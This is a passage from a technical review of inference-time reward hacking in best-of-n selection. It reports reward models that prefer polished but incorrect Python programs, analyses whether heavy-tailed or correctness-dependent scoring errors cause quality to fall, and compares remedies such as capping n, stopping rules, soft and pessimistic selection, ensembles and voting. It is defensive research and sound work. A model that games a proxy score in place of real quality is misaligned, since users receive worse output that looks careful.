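| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only one of the 65 combinations, which uses Eurus, has a statistically clear rise and fall in quality. The 95% interval for its drop is 1.8 to 10.0 points. Skywork-Llama has a similar curve, but its fall could be due to chance. The other four reward models lower quality from the second candidate on. For them, the last column shows how far quality falls below random selection, since a single candidate is a random pick. The loss is statistically clear for Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, but not for InternLM2-1.8B after a correction for testing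 many combinations.

Rank accuracy explains the difference between the two patterns, since a second candidate helps only if correct answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time. Eurus and Skywork-Llama have rank accuracies just above one half, and their results peak at two candidates. The four models with rank accuracies below one half do best with one candidate. They tend to score wrong programs above correct ones even in ordinary comparisons, so their failure is not confined to rare, extreme scores.

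Reward-model size did not reliably predict which models failed. Starling-34B and InternLM2-20B, larger relatives of two of the failing models, had a positive tail excess on the same task, but Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, failed.

The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Between Eurus's best n and 32 candidates, accuracy fell by 1.1 points on the Llama programs and 17.8 points on the Haiku programs. The other five reward models also helped with some language models and hurt with others, so a reward model that works on one language model's code may not work on another's.

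The highest-scoring wrong programs were polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function, document it and include a prose explanation. However, they were 13 percentage points less likely to include examples or assertions. These correlations, all from the same set of programs, do not prove that polish raised the scores, but they are consistent with the reward models responding to signs of careful work that do not show whether a program runs correctly.

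As a check on the method, Gui and colleagues included a deliberately shallow scorer based on verbosity. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the test can detect negative values, even though it found none for the learned models outside code.

### Whether heavy tails explain the falls

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distribution for Starling-RM-7B-alpha, one of the reward models that failed in the code study. Its scores looked light-tailed on text written by Llama 7B-chat and ambiguous on random tokens. When it chose among 32 Python programs, its choices were 16.5 points less accurate than random ones. On the other four tasks in the public data, its highest-scoring responses were more accurate than average.

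This is evidence against tail weight being the only cause of failure, but the two studies scored different text. Kwa and colleagues did not measure Starling's scores on code, where its errors might have a heavier tail.

Even then, the explanation would fail, because independent error cannot push the winner below μ. The harmful results for Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron therefore show that their errors depend on whether a program is correct. A heavy tail might add to the damage, for example if only wrong programs received enormous scores, but dependence must be part of the cause.

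Tulu's answer-only result supports the same conclusion. The top 1% of its answers were less accurate than the average answer by 1.3 to 4.8 points (95% interval). The early peak alone would not have been enough to establish this, because independent Student-t error with 1 degree of freedom also produces a peak at around 5 candidates.

The result for Eurus is less certain. By the earlier formula, a rank accuracy of 54% means that drawing a second candidate gains at most about 2 points, so a later loss of 5.9 points would leave the winner about 4 points below random selection. But the interval for that loss extends down to 1.8 points, which would put the winner roughly level with random selection. Independent, heavy-tailed error remains possible for the combined data, though it would not explain why the tail excess changes sign between language models.

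The published curves do not identify what caused the older declines in quality. Cobbe and colleagues' reward model produced probabilities, which are bounded, but bounded scores can rank candidates in the same order as heavy-tailed ones. Gao and colleagues' formula would predict lower quality than random selection if extrapolated far enough beyond their measurements.

The public data also could not have shown much of a heavy-tail effect, even if one existed. With Student-t error and 3 degrees of freedom, accuracy in the right-or-wrong example falls from 73% at 11 candidates to about 70% at 32. The interval for Eurus extends about 4 points on either side of the estimate, so a 3-point loss would usually go undetected. The lack of clear declines outside code is therefore evidence against large, early declines, but little evidence against slow ones.

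### Which measurements predicted the failures

Gui and colleagues also measured rank accuracy in the test of warning signs described earlier, which used the two halves of each combination's data. In the table, the area under the curve is the probability that a warning sign ranks a case that benefited from fewer candidates above one that did not. Average precision shows how many of the highest-ranked cases benefited, and guessing gives about 0.07 on this data.

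| Warning sign | Needs correctness labels | Area under the curve (95% interval) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | yes | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 |
| Low rank accuracy | yes | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 |
| Wide spread among the top scores | no | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 |

Tail excess and rank accuracy were about equally good. The difference in area was 0.012, and its interval includes zero. One would expect this if most of the failing reward models order ordinary pairs of programs badly. Tail excess would have a clearer advantage for a reward model that ranks most outputs well and goes wrong only among the highest-scoring ones, as in the simulations where the worst outputs had the noisiest scores. The public data contain no clear example of such a model.

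Also, eight of the nine cases that benefited are code generation and one is GPQA, and some pairs are halves of the same combination. The comparison therefore largely tests whether a measurement can identify a few reward models that are bad at judging Python.

Score spread performed poorly, which is evidence against using it as a warning sign. This result is only indirect evidence about heavy tails, because 32 scores per prompt are too few to estimate a tail index, and Gui and colleagues did not try to estimate one.

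### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would shuffle the reward model's errors at random among labelled answers to one problem, which would break the link between error and quality while leaving the errors unchanged. The experimenter would fix in advance how many points a correct answer deserves over a wrong one, then subtract those points from the scores of the correct answers to leave the error of every answer. After shuffling the errors among all the answers, the experimenter would add the points back to the correct answers and run best-of-n on the new scores.

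The shuffled errors have the same distribution, including the same tail, but no longer depend on correctness. If quality still rises and then falls toward μ, the tail is heavy enough to cause a fall by itself. If quality keeps rising, the original fall came from dependence. Repeating the shuffle many times would average out the chance effects of any single shuffle.

Shuffling the errors would affect the two earlier examples differently. With normal errors of standard deviation 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the winner among 1,000 candidates is correct 21% of the time, and shuffling would raise that to about 89%. With independent Student-t error and 3 degrees of freedom, the winner would still be correct 58% of the time on average.

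The result depends on how many points a correct answer deserves and on the scale of the scores, so the test would need to try several reasonable values of each. It would also need far more than 32 answers per problem. Yano and colleagues' pools of 10,000 answers are large enough and include programming problems, where the public data suggest that failures are most likely.

Shuffling cannot show what creates the dependence. For code, researchers could remove the documentation and surrounding prose from wrong programs with high scores, without changing what the programs do, then make the same edits to correct programs and score everything again. If the documentation and prose mislead the reward model, the wrong programs should lose more points than the correct ones, and best-of-n should recover some of its accuracy. Running the test on programs by both Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 Haiku would also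 show whether differences in presentation explain why Eurus helps with one and harms with the other.

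## How to choose a candidate when the top scores may be wrong

The competing explanations lead to different advice. If heavy-tailed error is the main danger, as Thomas and Kwa argued, a developer should look for an evaluator with light-tailed errors. If practical sample sizes are too small for the limiting behavior to appear, the developer can keep using best-of-n and needs to test it only at the n in use. If large errors fall mainly on bad outputs, the developer has to check whether the highest-scoring outputs are good. Researchers have turned this advice into several selection rules but have compared few of them on the same data.

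### Capping the number of candidates

The most direct remedy is to measure the quality of responses at the top of the score range and lower n if that quality is poor. Gui and colleagues do this with the tail excess, which is the average quality in the top band of scores minus the average quality for the prompt.

Suppose a language model writes eight programs for one prompt. Ordered from the highest score to the lowest, they are wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Half are right, so the average is 50%. The top eighth is one program, and it is wrong, so the tail excess is 0% − 50%, or −50 points.

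The same list gives the result of best-of-n for every n up to 8. With two candidates there are 28 possible pairs. The second-ranked program ranks higher in 6 of them, the third in 5, the fourth in 4 and the sixth in 2, so best-of-two returns a right program in 17 of 28 cases, or 61%. The same counting for larger batches gives the rest of the table.

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
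| Winner right | 50% | 61% | 57% | 49% | 38% | 25% | 13% | 0% |

The best cap here is 2. A real audit would average such curves over many prompts, because the curve from a single list mostly reflects chance. It would then compare the cap with the original n on prompts not used to choose the cap. Otherwise the gain would look too large, as in the optimizer's curse.

Gui and colleagues tested this procedure on the split halves they used for the warning signs, each with about 250 prompts and 8,000 labelled answers. If the top four of 32 answers were less accurate than average in one half, they picked the best cap from eight values between 1 and 32; otherwise they kept all 32. They measured the effect on the other half, then swapped the halves. The gain over best-of-32 was 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68) and 9.2 points in the six with a negative tail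 excess (5.2 to 13.8).

Those six combinations account for nearly all of the gain. More than four fifths of it comes from the four reward models whose best n was 1, and capping n at 1 means not using the reward model at all. Only two combinations had a cap above 1. Eurus gained 5.9 points and Skywork-Llama gained 3.9, though the Skywork-Llama gain could be due to chance after a correction for testing many combinations. So far, the procedure has mainly helped to detect reward models unsuitable for a task.

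The tail excess depends on the width of the band. Using the top eight answers instead of the top four makes the tail excess for Eurus slightly positive (+0.3 points), although its accuracy still falls after two candidates. In the example with eight programs, widening the band to two raises the tail excess to zero. A developer need not rely on one band, because the same labels are enough to compute the whole curve.

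### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the scores. As candidates for a prompt arrive, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores, treating the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. It stops sampling when there are at least 32 candidates, the wrong-answer component has the larger standard deviation, and the number of candidates has reached n*, the estimated number at which the top score among wrong answers equals the top score among correct ones. It then returns the highest-scoring candidate.

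Suppose that after 64 candidates the fitted components have means of 6 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The crossover formula gives n* ≈ 90, so the developer keeps sampling. But this estimate is very sensitive to error in the standard deviation of the lower-mean component. Even if the developer knew which component each score came from, with 32 in each, the standard error of that standard deviation would be about 0.25. If it were 1.75 instead of 2, n* would be about 3,000, and if it were 2.25, n* would be about 18.

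The table shows results with a planned 8,192 candidates, first for all problems and then for the subset where Yano and colleagues say reward hacking occurs. Each accuracy cell gives the figure without the rule, then with it.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, subset | Candidates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 37.3% / 37.3% | 3.7% / 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 37.5% / 37.6% | 17.9% / 20.0% | 21.0% |
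| Skywork Qwen 8B | 39.5% / 39.4% | 4.9% / 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Allen AI RB2 | 34.3% / 35.0% | 5.7% / 11.6% | 32.0% |

In the subset, the rule recovered 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost when the number of candidates rose from 32 to 8,192. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the main benefit was saving computation.

Drawing fewer candidates for every problem would also save computation, so it is fairer to compare the stopping rule with a smaller fixed n that uses the same average computation. Yano and colleagues did not make this comparison, but interpolating between the published accuracies gives an estimate. By this estimate, the stopping rule is no better than the fixed n with a planned 512 candidates. With 8,192, it is ahead by 0.1 to 0.2 points for the three Skywork models and by 0.8 points for Allen AI's. Yano and colleagues did find their rule as good as or better than five variants of a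 stopping rule by Kalayci and co-authors at the same average computation.

The rule can fail if the fit assigns the components to the wrong groups. In 11% of the problem instances, wrong answers have the higher average score, so the fit would label them as correct. In 9.7% of instances, the scores of wrong answers also vary more, and the rule never stops, even though every extra candidate lowers the chance of selecting a correct answer if scores are normally distributed. In the other 1.4%, the scores of correct answers vary more, and the rule may stop during an early dip in accuracy that more candidates would have reversed.

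Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the two means differ by at least 1. This reduces the 1.4% to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of instances in which stopping should help from 70.8% to 57.2%. The stricter rule therefore keeps 81% of the instances in which stopping should help. They describe it as keeping 57% of the possible cases, but that figure is a share of all instances.

These figures come from labelled scores and assume that the fit separates correct answers from wrong ones, which it may not do. Many real score distributions have a long lower tail. Fitting two normal components to a single group with that shape tends to produce a narrow component at the top and a wide one below. The rule counts this pattern as a warning, even if both components contain the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

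### Selecting less greedily

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(γS), where S is the candidate's score and γ sets how strongly the choice favors high scores. At γ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as γ grows the method approaches best-of-n, which always returns the top scorer. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and γ = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

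With scores of 50, 2 and 1, however, soft best-of-n picks the first candidate almost every time, so using it on raw scores gives little protection against the very large errors a heavy tail can produce. Gui and colleagues avoid this by replacing each score with its rank among the candidates, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With 32 candidates and γ = 4, the top scorer then has about a 12% chance of being picked, no matter how far its score is above the others.

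*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n in which the number of candidates is random. It approximates the rule that achieves the highest average score for a given KL divergence. Applying that rule exactly would require summing over every possible continuation of a text. When scores are uniform between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the exact rule's at the same average score. This result is about the score and does not show that the selected outputs are better.

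Capping, soft selection by rank and Best-of-Poisson all limit the weight on the very top of the score range in nearly the same way. In the invented example near the start, where a flaw affects the top 1% of scores, the best cap gives a correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 42% for best-of-100. Best-of-Poisson at its best setting, which uses about seven candidates on average, and soft selection by rank from a large pool both give 75%.

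A developer who trusted the labels could do better still by choosing a candidate outside the flawed band of scores. Returning the fifth-highest-scoring of 100 candidates would give a correct answer nearly 80% of the time, provided the labels are right about where the flaw is.

The similarity also appears in real data. Gui and colleagues tuned soft selection by rank on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The method gained 9.2 points in the six failing combinations, the same as the cap, and 0.68 points over all 65. These averages imply that it lost about 0.2 points per combination in the other 59, where the cap changed almost nothing. Soft selection also requires generating and scoring all 32 candidates, while a cap avoids most of that work.

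HedgeTune, from the same paper as Best-of-Poisson, uses labelled outputs to choose n, γ or the Poisson mean. It converts the scores to quantiles, estimates the calibration curve Q and looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection no longer changes expected quality. For best-of-n, that means solving

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

which sets the derivative of the quantile identity with respect to n to zero. A stronger but more expensive reward model, or a language model acting as judge, can supply the labels.

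The method relies on a theorem that quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states this for any bounded quality, but some bounded qualities have more than one. Suppose outputs are correct 20% of the time in the lower half of the scores, 80% between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 20% from there to the 99.9th, and 100% above that. Best-of-n accuracy rises to 56% at three candidates, falls to 24% at about 42 and reaches 96% by 3,000. The equation then has two solutions, and one of them is the worst n in that range. Calculating the whole curve of quality against n from ranked lists avoids the problem.

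The paper tests these methods in two settings. In the first, a language model wrote 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, and the experimenters made true quality fall as the score rose among the highest-scoring responses. When this affected the top 5% of responses, soft selection with a well-chosen γ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n once there were about 50 candidates. In the second, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, some of them noisy. Where best-of-n peaked and then declined as n grew, tuned soft selection reached the peak and stayed there. Random selection worked best where the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout.

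### The pessimistic rule

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) proposes a rule that maximises the average score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In a batch of n candidates, each candidate gets a weight equal to the amount by which its score exceeds a cut-off, and candidates below the cut-off get zero weight. The cut-off is set so that the weights add up to n · β.

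For example, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and β = 0.1, the weights must add up to 0.4. A cut-off of 0.65 gives the top two candidates weights of 0.25 and 0.15, so the rule returns the first 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%.

The pessimistic rule multiplies an output's probability by at most 1 + (top score − mean score)/β. If scores are bounded, this limit does not grow with n, unlike the limit for best-of-n. Gui and colleagues describe the rule as scaling-monotone, meaning a larger n should not worsen its results. The protection is weaker on raw scores with a heavy tail, because the top score keeps rising as n grows, which raises the limit.

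A short calculation shows what such a rule can guarantee. Let ε be the root-mean-square error over the language model's outputs, and let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of some selection rule. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error of the selected outputs is at most ε · √C in size, so their average quality is at least their average score minus ε · √C. A rule that maximises this lower bound has

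expected quality ≥ quality of the comparison rule − 2 · ε · √C*,

where C* is the value of C for whatever rule serves as the comparison. The factor 2 arises because the comparison rule's score may understate its quality by ε · √C*, and the lower bound subtracts the same amount again. A chi-squared penalty gives the same result if β is ε/√C*. With a finite batch, there is some further loss.

C* is the coverage coefficient, and it is small when the language model already produces good outputs often. For right-or-wrong answers, C* is 1/μ when the comparison is a perfect selector that always returns one of the model's correct answers, where μ is the fraction of the model's answers that are correct. If half of all answers are correct and ε is 0.1, the guaranteed chance of a correct answer is 72%. If 1% are correct, the lower bound is negative, so it is uninformative. The guarantee holds for any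 error tail and any dependence between error and quality, but it is informative only when ε is less than √μ/2.

Hsu and colleagues tested a pessimistic rule and found that it resisted reward hacking but stopped improving early. The formula in their paper makes each weight proportional to the score, without a cut-off. In the four-candidate example, this gives probabilities of 35%, 31%, 23% and 12%, which is not far from random selection. If their experiments used this formula, the results understate how selective a pessimistic rule can be.

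### Adjusting caution to the scores

Best-of-Tails, which Hsu and colleagues propose, chooses between soft best-of-n and the pessimistic rule for each prompt. It uses the tail estimate κ described earlier, which is larger when more scores are close to the maximum. With κ₀ as the median of κ over all prompts, it sets

a = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

and gives each candidate a weight of [1 + (a − 1) · S/λ]^(1/(a−1)), where λ controls the overall strength. When few scores are near the maximum, a is close to 1 and the weights approach those of soft best-of-n. When many are, a is close to 2 and the weights increase linearly with the score.

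The behaviour changes abruptly. With λ = 0.01, a value that Hsu and colleagues use in one experiment, soft best-of-n is 22,000 times as likely to choose a candidate scoring 0.9 as one scoring 0.8. At the median prompt, where a is 1.5, the printed weights make it only 1.26 times as likely. For half of all prompts, the ratio is that low or lower.

The argument for the method is that strong selection has the smaller upper bound on lost quality when few scores are near the maximum, and cautious selection has the smaller one when many are. But a smaller upper bound does not prove that a rule loses less quality. When many answers score near the maximum, it is also impossible to tell from the scores alone whether those answers are excellent or overrated.

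Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 candidates. It beat every other rule when a Gemma-based reward model scored Mistral-7B's answers to competition mathematics. It matched best-of-n on Llama-3-3B's multiple-choice answers and ended near the pessimistic rule on Gemma-2-2B's grade-school mathematics. They published the results as curves without margins of error, so the size of the gain is unclear. They warn that the tail estimate is unreliable with fewer than about 50 candidates.

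### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by averaging. This reduces errors that differ between the models but not errors they share.

In the earlier normal example, quality has variance 1, error has variance 3, and the top-scoring of 100 candidates has an average quality 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose half of the error variance is shared by all the reward models and the rest is independent. Averaging the scores of five models raises this to 1.50 standard deviations, and averaging more models cannot raise it above 1.59.

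How the scores are combined matters more when the errors are heavy-tailed. If five models have independent errors with tail index 3, averaging their scores makes very large errors 25 times rarer but leaves the index at 3, so the winner's quality still returns to μ, but at a larger n. The median exceeds a high level only if at least three models make a large error on the same output, which raises the index to 9. The minimum exceeds it only if all five do, which raises the index to 15. But the minimum also rejects good outputs that a single model underrates, and neither the median nor the minimum removes a large error that all five models share.

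Reward models are likely to share errors when they learn from the same annotators or start from the same pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Gui and colleagues' results on code suggest why. The six reward models that failed come from five model families, yet the wrong programs each one scored highest tended to be polished in the same ways. Averaging the six models' scores would probably keep the preference for polish, but adding some of the seven models that did not fail might help.

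### Voting among the top candidates

When candidates end in a final answer that can be compared, such as a number, the system can keep several high-scoring candidates and return their most common answer. A related method, *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha et al., 2025), applies best-of-n to many random subsets of the candidates and returns the answer that wins most often.

Voting among the top-scoring candidates can overcome independent, heavy-tailed error. In the right-or-wrong example with Student-t error and 3 degrees of freedom, the top scorer among 100 candidates is correct 66% of the time. If all wrong answers agree, which is the hardest case for voting, a vote among the top five is correct about 85% of the time. Among 1,000 candidates, the top scorer is correct only 58% of the time, but a vote among the top 50 is correct more than 99% of the time, because each of those 50 has about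 a 71% chance of being correct and their errors are independent.

The number of top-scoring candidates that vote has to grow with n, because a fixed number would come from further and further into the unreliable part of the tail. Cobbe and colleagues saw this pattern on grade-school mathematics, where three to five voters worked best with 100 solutions and about 30 worked best with 3,200.

Voting does not remove errors that favour the same wrong answer. In the earlier example with normal errors, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones, about 57% of the top-scoring 5% of candidates are correct, but only 41% of the top 1% are. With enough candidates, a vote among the top 5% is therefore almost always right, while one among the top 1% is almost always wrong. Labels are still useful for choosing how many candidates to include in the vote.

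### Requirements and missing comparisons

| Remedy | What it needs | What it assumes about the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | Labelled outputs for the task | They resemble those on the labelled prompts |
| Two-component stopping | Scores for at least 32 candidates | Scores are normal, and wrong answers score lower on average but vary more |
| Soft selection by rank, Best-of-Poisson | Labels for tuning | Scores just below the top are more reliable than the very top |
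| Pessimistic rule | Bounded scores and a penalty strength | The typical error is small compared with √μ |
| Best-of-Tails | Scores with a known maximum | Errors do more harm when many scores are near the maximum |
| Ensemble | Several reward models | The models make different errors |
| Vote among top scorers | Comparable final answers | They do not favour one wrong answer |

Two-component stopping fits the view that dependence is the main problem, since it is designed to detect wrong answers with a larger spread. Ensembles that use the median or minimum help most if the problem is heavy-tailed error that differs between models. A cap works under either view because it uses measured quality and doesn't require an explanation of the errors.

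No study has tested all these remedies on the same candidates. Gui and colleagues compared a cap with soft selection by rank, Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-n, soft selection and a pessimistic rule, and Yano and colleagues compared stopping rules with one another. None included ensembles or voting. Hsu and colleagues also did not test code generation, where the clearest failures occur.

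Gui and colleagues left out Best-of-Tails because the public scores have no known maximum, and they left out the pessimistic rule because the data do not include the language models' likelihoods. The pessimistic rule may need only the candidates and their scores, because candidates sampled from a language model already appear in proportion to their likelihood. Replacing scores with ranks would also give a bounded scale, so researchers could test the pessimistic rule on the same programs on which the six reward models failed.
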